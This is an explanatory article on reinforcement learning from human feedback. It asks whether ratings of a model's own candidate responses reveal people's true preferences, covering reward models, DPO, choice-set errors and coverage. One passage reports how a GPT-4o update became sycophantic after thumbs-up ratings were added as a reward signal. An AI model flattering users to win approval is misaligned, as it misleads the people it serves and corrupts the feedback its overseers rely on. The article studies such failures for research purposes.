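# Whether human feedback reflects true preferences when people rate only what a system already produces

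## What is recorded when people rate a model's outputs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the system learns by trial and error to collect a high total. For many tasks, such as writing a good letter of condolence, nobody knows how to specify that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to work from 2011 that inferred a system's objective from comparisons between behaviours. According to the survey, people find such feedback much easier to give than demonstrations, and they can judge a performance without being able to match it.

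Researchers were training language models on human feedback by 2019, and the method is now commonly used to turn a program that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions. Raters usually choose among two to four responses that a model has already written to a prompt. If they would have preferred a response outside that set, the data does not record it. How much this matters depends on the details of the rating procedure.

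### One rating, from prompt to record

Some users who type "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that speaks to their faith, and others would like a secular one about how healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain that if the model hardly ever writes the religious reply, the ratings cannot show that anybody wants it. The rest of this discussion assumes that the model almost always writes the secular reply. Zhang and colleagues also found this lean when they measured the values expressed in the outputs of 21 models.

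The developer first draws a prompt from a large store. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for later assistants, some from its customers and some from the raters (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The model then generates the candidate set, the responses the rater will see. A language model picks one word or word fragment at a time, partly at random, so the same prompt gives different text on different runs. The sampling distribution, written μ, is how often each possible response turns up as a candidate.

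If μ produces a religious reply once in a hundred draws, a set of two candidates pairs a religious reply with a secular one about 2% of the time, and a set of four includes at least one religious reply about 4% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the rater compares only secular replies and picks one, perhaps for its warmth.

The rater is seldom the person who wrote the prompt. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, and asked them to infer what the user had meant. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since four ranked responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may misjudge what the user intended. They also report that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, and that contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In the grief example, the data would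 therefore usually record one stranger's view of which reply a bereaved person would prefer.

The training file contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but rating interfaces often collect more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's annotators marked each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also answer that neither response was valid, which comes closest to letting a rater object to the whole candidate set. For sensible reasons of data quality, Wang and colleagues removed every sample in which even one annotator had chosen that option, along with samples on which annotators disagreed widely, and left ties out of reward-model training. A religious reader shown two secular condolences would probably not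 call them invalid anyway, since a response can be valid and still be far from what the reader wanted.

Written reasons also tend to be left out of training. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of anonymised research reports from AI systems. They had to choose one report from each pair and note their main reason. The researchers used the notes for auditing but not for training. Training data can also omit how strongly a rater preferred one output. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert recounts that Anthropic's early work collected ratings on an eight-point scale, then reduced each to a win or loss before fitting the reward model.

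### From choices to scores

People do not always choose consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair had been equally hard and the two sessions independent, that rate would fit people who choose the response they prefer 80% of the time. Any method that learns from choices has to allow for this noise.

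The usual allowance is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a score r and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here β is choice sharpness, or how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. When β is near zero, people choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they almost always pick the higher-scoring response. Doubling β and halving the scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the scores, and developers normally set it to 1. A response then has a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is 1 higher, and 88% when its score is 2 higher.

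The developer next fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of a next word. Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31 and the adjustment is larger.

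The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points to every possible response to the grief prompt would not change any prediction. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that responses written by their contractors had an average score of zero. A high score for a secular condolence therefore means the reward model predicts that raters would prefer it to lower-scoring replies to the same prompt, but a reader might still not be content with it. The reward model also scores religious condolences, even when no rater has ever compared one.

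### Tuning the language model

In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this can carry the model a long way from ordinary text. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, the reference policy, and charge a cost for moving away from it. The quantity to be maximised is

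average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and equals zero when the two are the same. The weight λ sets the price of the KL penalty. (Many papers write this weight as β, which has nothing to do with choice sharpness.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

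Under the best solution to this trade-off, the trained model's probability of writing a response is proportional to the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/λ). Suppose the reference policy gives the religious condolence a 1% chance and the secular one 99%, but the reward model has still learned to score the religious reply 1 point higher. With λ = 1, the trained model writes the religious reply only 2.7% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it does so 99.6% of the time. The model's starting habits therefore affect the result twice, first through the candidates that people rate and again through the reference policy, and the second effect is stronger when λ is larger. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the trained model does too, however high the response's score.

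Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, rearranges this solution so that a response's score equals λ times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy, plus a constant that cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. Developers can substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

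### Where the candidates come from

The oldest way to produce responses for raters to compare is to sample one language model several times. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four samples. The researchers chose four partly because a person who has already read the prompt can judge extra responses with little extra effort. The samples differ only by chance, and developers can make them more or less varied by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is.

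Candidate responses can also come from several models. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and always paired responses from different models. This widens the choice, but only as far as the models differ. Zhang and colleagues observe that existing datasets typically generate candidates independently, whether from one model or many. If the other candidates are all secular, a religious reply is therefore no more likely to be generated.

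Candidates can also come from an earlier version of the model in training. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from models trained only on human-written examples, and a smaller number used responses from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Strictly speaking, on-policy feedback means ratings of responses from the model currently being trained. Lambert says that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models, and that they generally consider such data the best for training.

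It is hard to tell how closely the leading developers follow that advice in 2026. Lambert describes companies that buy human comparisons from specialist vendors, in weekly batches under contracts that may run for six weeks, and consumer products that occasionally show a user two answers side by side. He also writes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model's developers have released both their full human preference data and an account of how they gathered it. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, which they take as a sign that human ratings remain valuable.

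The best-documented recent recipes use no human rater at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes 200,000 preference pairs for the version that reasons at length before answering. For each prompt, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the response labelled "chosen" and a far smaller one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the response labelled "rejected". The label records an assumption that the larger model reasons better. For the version that answers directly, the developers added pairs assessed by an AI judge. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the judge was GPT-4.1 and the responses came from a pool of 23 open models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different model whose developers reused the Qwen pairs, so its candidate responses also came from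 other models. Such data may improve mathematics and coding, as the Olmo team intended, but they contain no direct evidence of what any person prefers.

The KL penalty is also used less than before. The Olmo team dropped it in their later reinforcement learning stage, calling this common practice, and reported no harm. The rewards in that stage came from programs that check answers and from an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a reward model fitted to human choices.

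### What "true preference" can mean

Suppose a grieving believer sees two secular condolences and picks the warmer one. In one sense she has expressed her true preference, because she likes that response better than the other and would probably say so again. "True preference" in this sense is a fact about one person and one set of candidate responses. Lambert has this sense in mind when he cautions that the chosen answer is only better than its alternatives, and that every answer on the screen may be wrong.

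"True preferences" can also mean a stable ranking of all possible responses, including those that no model has written. The mathematics of RLHF rests on a similar assumption. Rafailov and colleagues start from a reward function that generates people's choices but that nobody can observe. The believer's ranking might put a religious condolence first, the warm secular reply some way below it, and the brisk secular reply last. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase this way when they imagine a person who is offered an apple or a banana but wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Such a ranking may not exist. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert points out that RLHF takes the existence of preferences for granted, that people's preferences drift with experience, and that they may shift even during a long series of comparisons.

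A true preference can also mean what a person would want after information and reflection. Ouyang and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguish revealed preferences, which show in choices, from ideal preferences, interests and values. The believer who ranks the religious reply first might change her mind once she considers that a program with no faith wrote it. She might decide that she would rather hear those words from her own congregation and have the program ask whom she has lost. InstructGPT's developers chose, "for simplicity", to aim for the user's intention as a contractor inferred it from the prompt, which is not exactly any of these.

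## What does a choice say about preferences when the options are limited?

When the grieving believer picks the warmer of two secular condolences, her choice is evidence that she likes warmth, but it doesn't show whether she wanted a prayer, because neither reply contained one. If a religious reply had also been on the screen, the same choice would have suggested that she did not want it. An observer therefore has to know a person's other options before concluding much from her choice.

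*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) turned this idea into a general method for using what people do to learn what they want. Its examples come from robotics, but the method also applies to ratings of text.

### From a choice to a conclusion

The recipe starts with the choice set, the options the person had. In a comparison, these are the two behaviours shown. In a demonstration, they are all the behaviours the person could have demonstrated. When someone switches a robot off, the options are pressing the button or leaving the robot alone.

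A second ingredient, the grounding function, maps each option to an outcome. A button press has value only through its outcome, which is the robot's behavior up to that point followed by standing still. Leaving the button alone maps to the robot carrying on.

The recipe then assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the better outcome. If r(c) is the value of the outcome that follows from option c, the chance of choosing c from the set C is

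P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

where β is choice sharpness. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The last step is Bayes' rule. The system takes each hypothesis about the person's preferences and multiplies its prior probability by the chance that someone with those preferences would have made the observed choice. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

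The sum at the bottom of the formula includes the options the person turned down. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates a route herself, the robot can learn about both, because she could also have shown a route that never reached the goal. This extra information is reliable only if she had those other routes in mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the system may be wrong about an implicit choice set, since nobody observes it.

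### A shopper who notices one packet

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a system infers a person's preferences from a choice but is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In their opening example, a shop stocks an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it.

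They give no figures for the example, but simple ones show how large the error can be. Suppose a system starts with two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, the shopper likes flashy packaging, and the flashy packet is worth 1 unit more to her than the plain one. In the second, she likes good value, and the plain packet is worth 1 unit more. Let β be 2.

If the system correctly treats the one packet she noticed as her only option, the odds stay even, because she would buy that packet under either hypothesis. If it wrongly treats her as having considered both packets, it calculates that someone who loves flashy packaging would make this purchase 88% of the time and someone who loves value only 12% of the time. The probability it assigns to her liking flashy packaging then rises from 50% to 88%, to 98% after a second identical purchase, and to more than 99% after a third. More data of this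 kind makes the system more confident but no more accurate.

The system does better if it accounts for uncertainty about what she saw. If it assigns a 50% chance that she noticed only the flashy packet, the first purchase moves the probability to 63%.

### How much a wrong guess costs

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors with simulated people and robots on 20-by-20 grids, where some squares contained lava and one corner was the goal. The robot had to infer how much the person disliked lava and long routes from the route she chose. She picked the best route in her own choice set, but the robot assumed she had picked from a different set. The researchers then calculated regret, which is how much worse the robot's next route was, by the person's true preferences, than the route it would have taken if it had assumed the correct set. Regret is negative when the mistake led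 to a better route.

They sorted the mistakes by whether the person could choose the best option in either set and by how the robot's assumed set related to her real one.

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller than the real set | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger than the real set | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps the real set | −0.001 |
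| No | Larger than the real set | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlaps the real set | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. A few cases of very high regret produced the high average in the last row, where the largest regret was 24.7.

The first two rows are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the assumed and real sets trade places, a mistake that hurt the robot's results now helps them by the same amount, so the expected regret across both directions is zero. The theorem has two main conditions. Each pair of sets must be as likely as the same pair swapped, and the person must make the same choice from either set. Ratings of language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. A model tends to leave out the same kinds of reply, so a system that assumes people considered everything errs in only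 one direction. The believer would also choose differently if she were offered a religious reply.

A fifth grid tested a more realistic mistake. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". One route avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so she didn't consider it and instead demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot wrongly assumed that she had considered the lava-free route and rejected it, and this single mistake led to a regret of 0.666.

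In the worst class, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person prefers. In one case, the person had two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. Among the routes the robot assumed were available, this one was the longest and had the most lava. Someone who disliked lava would hardly ever have chosen it from that set, so the robot, using Bayes' rule, raised the probability that the person likes long routes through lava.

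This reversal cannot happen if the assumed set includes everything the person could really have chosen and she had at least two options of different value, because the set then contains something worse that she turned down. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a set that is too large rather than one that is too small. But this advice would not have helped with the peanuts. The shopper noticed only one packet, so if she likes value, the assumed set contained nothing worse than what she bought. The researchers also caution that they mostly drew choice sets at random, which is not how people overlook things.

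### Reading a side-by-side rating

A side-by-side comparison avoids the simplest form of the shopper problem because the developer knows which responses the rater saw. If the system applies the formula to the two secular condolences, the religious reply isn't in the sum, and the rating alone gives no reason to change the estimate of that reply's value. People can still misinterpret the result.

Lambert warns against reading "better of these two" as "good". It is also a mistake to read the choice as a rejection of options that weren't offered. Suppose a system starts with even odds that she prefers religious or secular replies, again with a gap of 1 unit and β = 2. It treats the two secular replies she is shown as equally good in other respects. Her choice between them should leave the odds even. If the system wrongly assumes that she also considered a religious reply, the probability that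 she prefers secular ones rises to 81%.

Developers come close to this second mistake when they train a model to imitate winning responses. Imitation treats the winner like a demonstration, which Jeon and colleagues interpret as a choice among everything possible. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such a step in building a chatbot for social conversation. The developers generated several responses to each prompt, picked the one that a reward model scored highest, and added it to the training examples if its score passed a threshold. The threshold can keep out the best of a bad set, but only to the extent that the reward model gives bad responses low scores.

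Even when the set is known, a rater may miss something in it that they would care about a great deal, such as a false claim in the middle of a long answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting choice sharpness, β, vary between pairs. It is high when a difference is easy to spot and low when spotting it takes effort. An even split of votes could then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that most raters overlooked a large difference. More votes on the same pair would not show which, because choices alone are not enough to separate β from the difference in value.

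Uneven attention can also put the scores in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is better than B, and B is better than C by the same amount. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is the easiest to see. The majority is right about every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B above A. Accounting for B's large win over C requires pushing their scores far apart, which lifts B past A.

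Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. In 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, 4.2% of the variation in the log odds of winning could not be explained by giving each chatbot a single score, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. Pooling different prompts and voters could also have caused the misfit, so it is only weak evidence of inattention.

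The time people take to choose may help distinguish options that are nearly equal from a difference they overlooked. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice showed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Annotation platforms typically record how long raters take, but judging angles is much simpler than comparing long answers.

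### Thumbs-up, edits and continued use

Once a chatbot is in public use, people usually see one response at a time, so the developer has to guess what a user who gives a thumbs-up was comparing the response with. Jeon and colleagues point to experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected. Suppose two users both value a response at 3 units, but one expected 2 and the other expected 4. With β = 2 and only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to choose from, the first gives a thumbs-up 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time.

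Users can also press neither button, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback of this kind. A user who presses neither might be content or indifferent, or might have left in frustration. Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the decision to give one kind of feedback rather than another as a choice in its own right, but that requires another guess about which kinds the person considered.

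In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up has usually not seen a candid answer to the same question, so the rating cannot show which she would have preferred. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists the new signal among several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company wrote that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

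An edit reveals more, because the user can add something the model did not write. If the believer adds a line of scripture to a secular condolence, she shows a preference that comparing secular replies could not have revealed. The safest conclusion is only that she prefers the edited version to the original. Concluding that she prefers it to every other possible edit assumes that she considered rewriting the whole message, when she may have had time to fix only one line.

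Continued use is harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* describes week-long tests in which developers randomly gave some users a new version of their chatbot and others the current one, then compared how much each group used it. One new version raised a measure of usage among active users by 18.2%. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new version kept people chatting more than the current one. But each user was choosing between chatting and doing something else, not between the two versions, and someone with nothing better to do may carry on with a chatbot she finds mediocre.

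Users' replies can also mislead, since a polite person may thank an assistant that has failed her. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when she can check the result, and discarding unclear reactions rather than guessing. It suggests purchases and cancelled bookings as evidence less affected by politeness, but notes that researchers who learn from clicks treat them as relative preferences because behaviour is biased too.

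Attempts to train on such signals have had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from users' follow-up messages in two large sets of chatbot conversations. Training on the content of that feedback, such as a request for clarification, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* reports more success with a model that predicted preferences from the behaviour of 59 paid participants. Training on the model's predictions improved answers more than training with a standard reward model that read only the text. But behaviour varied widely between people and depended heavily on response length.

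Measuring feedback better does not give people more options to choose from. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns designers that people's behaviour in an app depends on what they can see and do there, and rarely reveals new things they might like. Even small changes to the interface can alter the feedback.

### When the options a person considered are unknown

Economists faced the same difficulty when inferring shoppers' preferences from their purchases. The traditional theory of revealed preference holds that a person who buys one product when another is available prefers the one she bought. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that this follows only if she considered both. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results may miss the product she would have liked best. Without assumptions about what shoppers notice, any choice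 is compatible with any preference, because a shopper may have overlooked everything except what she picked.

Masatlioglu and colleagues show that some preferences can be inferred from choices even when a person doesn't notice every option. They make one modest assumption, that removing an option she did not notice does not change which other options she considers. Suppose she chooses A, but chooses something else when B is removed. She must have noticed B, or removing it would have made no difference. Since she noticed B and still chose A, she prefers A to B.

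They apply this to a customer who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. She ranks four products A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The aisle holds two products, and the shop puts C and D there whenever it has them. B is too bulky to share an aisle with D, and A goes there only if space is left. With everything in stock, she buys C. When D sells out, B takes its place and she buys B. When C sells out too, A takes its place and she buys A.

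The removals show that she prefers B to D. Taking away D made her switch from C to another option, so she prefers C to D. Taking away C made her switch from B to another option, so she prefers B to C, and therefore B to D. A simple reading of her purchases would wrongly rank D above B, because she never buys B while D is in stock.

This method depends on seeing a choice change. If a person's choices are perfectly consistent, they reveal nothing about her preferences, because she may always be picking her favourite or always noticing only one option. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding other evidence of attention, such as eye-tracking, or making a stronger assumption. For instance, if people always consider at least two options, choices between pairs reveal the full ranking. A side-by-side rating nearly guarantees that the rater considers two options, provided that she reads both responses.

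The method can uncover a preference for a product the customer overlooked on the shelf, but not for one the shop never stocked. Similarly, if a model almost never writes a religious condolence, there is nothing to take away, and the developer would have to add one to the candidate set to find out whether the believer prefers it.

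## What can a reward model know about responses nobody rated?

A reward model returns a score for any text, including the religious condolence that raters never saw. That score looks just like the score of a reply that hundreds of people compared. Whether to trust the condolence's score depends on how the network generalizes from the replies people did compare.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose raters prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, with choice sharpness β set to 1 as usual, each result implies a reward gap of 1 point. A is then 2 points above C, so the model predicts that raters would prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody compares them. A chain of comparisons determines the reward gap between any two responses in it.

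Now suppose raters also compare D with E, but never compare either one with A, B or C. These comparisons determine the gap between D's and E's scores, but not the gap between the two groups. A developer could add 100 points to the scores of both D and E without changing the predicted probability of any recorded choice. Responses to different prompts always form separate groups like these, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the best that training can achieve as scores that are correct except for an unknown added constant, which can differ for every prompt.

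Some chains also rest on too few comparisons to help much. If C appears in only one comparison and loses it, the best-fitting scores put C infinitely far below its opponent. The gap stays finite only because developers place limits on training.

Even a complete chain of comparisons leaves the scores without a natural zero, so researchers set one by convention, as InstructGPT's developers did. Christiano, Leike and colleagues shifted their scores so that they averaged zero in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the average score of the untuned model's responses to zero in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

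The lack of a zero point matters most when every candidate is bad. Raters might prefer condolence message A to message B 73% of the time whether both are excellent or both would upset any mourner. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, separate these cases by adding an outside option, which lets raters reject every candidate. A response's score is then the logarithm of how often raters pick it minus the logarithm of how often they reject the whole set, so a score of zero means the two are equally likely.

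If raters pick A 60% of the time, B 22% and neither 18%, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. If they pick A 22% of the time, B 8% and neither 70%, the scores are −1.2 and −2.2. In both cases A wins 73% of the time among raters who pick a reply, so the two cases would look the same in ordinary comparisons.

Rho and Lee show that this problem grows when a system generates many responses and returns the highest-scoring one. In their experiments, the system returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses when it generated 32 samples as when it generated one. Letting the system return nothing when no response cleared a threshold cut these failures by 70%. The developer still has to guess what was missing, since a religious user who rejects two secular replies hasn't said what she wanted.

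### A worked example

Let A be a warm secular condolence, B a brisk secular one and D a religious one that no rater has seen. Raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, so if B's score is 0, A's is 1. D appears in no comparison, so its score doesn't affect how well the reward model fits the data. The average penalty per comparison is 0.58 whether D scores +5 or −5.

The difference matters once the developer tunes the language model. Suppose the reference policy writes A 49.5% of the time, B 49.5% of the time, and D 1% of the time. Each reply's share of the trained model's output is again proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/λ).

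With λ = 1, A's weight is 0.495 × e¹ = 1.346 and B's is 0.495. If D scores +5, its weight is 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.484, which is 45% of the total. If D scores −5, its weight is 0.00007, and the trained model writes D about once in 27,000 replies.

| KL penalty weight λ | Probability of D if it scores +5 | Probability of D if it scores −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.99% | Effectively zero |

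A large λ limits the damage from a wrong score, but it also limits what the model learns from the ratings. With λ = 5, the trained model writes A only about 54% of the time, even though raters clearly prefer it to B.

One comparison between D and B would almost settle whether D's true score is +5 or −5. A rater would prefer D 99.3% of the time if the score were +5 and 0.7% of the time if it were −5, so a win for D would be 148 times as likely under the higher score.

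### How the network fills the gap

In practice, the reward model is a single network that computes every score from features of the text, so training it on rated replies also changes the scores of unrated ones.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a reward model scores replies by a weighted sum of two features, warmth and religious content. If some of the rated replies include a line of scripture and others don't, the comparisons can determine how much weight religious content should get. The model can then score a fully religious reply that nobody rated. But if every rated reply is secular, any weight on religious content fits the data equally well. The model will still give religious content some weight, left over from the language model it started as or from accidents of training.

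Song and colleagues simulated both situations. In one, they gave each of 100 responses 16 numerical features and made its true value a weighted sum of them. They collected 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, leaving out the best one. The features of those 50 varied enough to identify all 16 weights. Training with a reward model and training with DPO both made the best response more likely. The responses that had won comparisons became less likely.

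In the other simulation, the values of the 500 responses were unrelated to one another, and the comparisons covered only half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the comparisons contained no information about which of those responses were good. The conditions in the successful simulation were also favorable, because the true values were weighted sums of features available to the model.

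These results may help explain researchers' finding that, in real language models, DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. The lost probability must move to text outside the data. Whether that is good depends on whether the features favor better text.

Even when a feature varies in the data, a reward model can misjudge it outside the range that raters saw. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better among the rated responses, a reward model may treat length as always good. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Similarly, a believer who likes a response with one line of scripture may not want a response that reads like a sermon.

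Comparisons can also be too easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or when to refuse, but not subtle truthfulness.

When responses have nothing in common, the best estimate for an unrated one is the average across all responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves this for a model in which each response's value is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The expected value of an unrated response stays at the overall mean, however many comparisons people make among the others. D would get an average score with a wide margin of error. An ordinary reward model returns only the score, so the developer cannot see the margin.

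### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how well the rated responses represent those the trained model may produce. Song and colleagues measure it by dividing how often a model writes a response by how often that response appears as a candidate for rating. A ratio of 100 means the trained model writes the response 100 times as often as it appears among the candidates. In their main analysis, the candidates come from the reference policy, so the sampling distribution μ is the reference policy's own distribution.

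Global coverage means that one finite ceiling holds for every possible model π, every prompt x and every response y:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_global

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to x, and π_ref is the reference policy. One possible model always writes the religious condolence. If the reference policy writes it 1% of the time, the ceiling must be at least 1/0.01 = 100, and if the reference policy never writes it, no finite ceiling exists.

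Local coverage applies the same test only to models whose KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is below a limit. The ceiling can be much lower because local coverage leaves out models further from the reference policy than training would take them.

DPO needs global coverage because it enforces closeness to the reference policy only on responses in the data. Suppose the reference policy writes each of two replies half the time and never writes a third, and raters like the first two equally. If the trained model writes each of those two 45.2% of the time, the remaining 9.6% can go to the third reply. With λ = 0.1, DPO's formula then gives the first two replies scores that are only 0.01 too low. Those scores are still equal, as they should be, so DPO's training loss is as low as it can be.

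The other 9.5% of the model's output is the third reply, which nobody has rated. The reference policy never writes this reply, so the KL divergence is infinite, which is the worst possible outcome under the objective DPO is supposed to maximise. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can return such a model whenever global coverage fails, even if its scores are nearly correct on the reference policy's responses. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the ratio between the two models' probabilities is more likely to be enormous than infinite.

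Training with a separate reward model avoids this failure. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses and the KL penalty applies to them, so it would penalize the third reply as soon as the model started writing it. The reward model scores these responses without new human ratings.

If the reward model keeps its scores between −R and R, moving away from the reference policy can raise the average score by at most 2R. The best policy's KL penalty therefore can't exceed 2R, which limits its KL divergence to 2R/λ. Local coverage up to that distance is enough for Song and colleagues' guarantee. For both methods, the shortfall from the best possible result is at most proportional to C√E, where E is the average squared error of the scores on the reference policy's responses. C is the global ceiling for DPO and the local ceiling, which is never higher, for reinforcement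 learning.

A trained model can have a small KL divergence from the original model and still make some rare responses far more likely. KL divergence is an average over the trained model's output, so a huge increase in one response's probability adds little to it if that response remains a modest share of the output. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original can reach roughly exp(KL/p), where p is the probability under the trained model.

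Suppose the reference policy gives a certain reply to a prompt once in 220,000 draws, and the trained model gives it 10% of the time. The reply is 22,000 times as common, but the KL divergence between the two models can be as low as 0.9. A developer could draw 100,000 responses to that prompt from the reference policy and probably never see the reply. If the reward model overrates it by 10 points, the mistake adds less than 0.0005 to the average squared error on the reference policy's responses and 10 to the average on the trained model's.

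Song and colleagues also supported their explanation with an experiment in which they added a KL penalty, measured on fresh, unrated samples, to ordinary DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. Both versions used the same ratings, so the improvement came from controlling what the model wrote beyond the rated responses. Full reinforcement learning still performed better, which suggests to the researchers that their theory may not explain all of its advantage.

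According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), even global coverage does not guarantee that DPO finds the best model. If the language model is too limited to represent the right scores, the outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data, and some mixtures of pairs push the model in the wrong direction. This is compatible with the guarantee from Song and colleagues, which assumes that training has produced accurate scores on the reference policy's responses.

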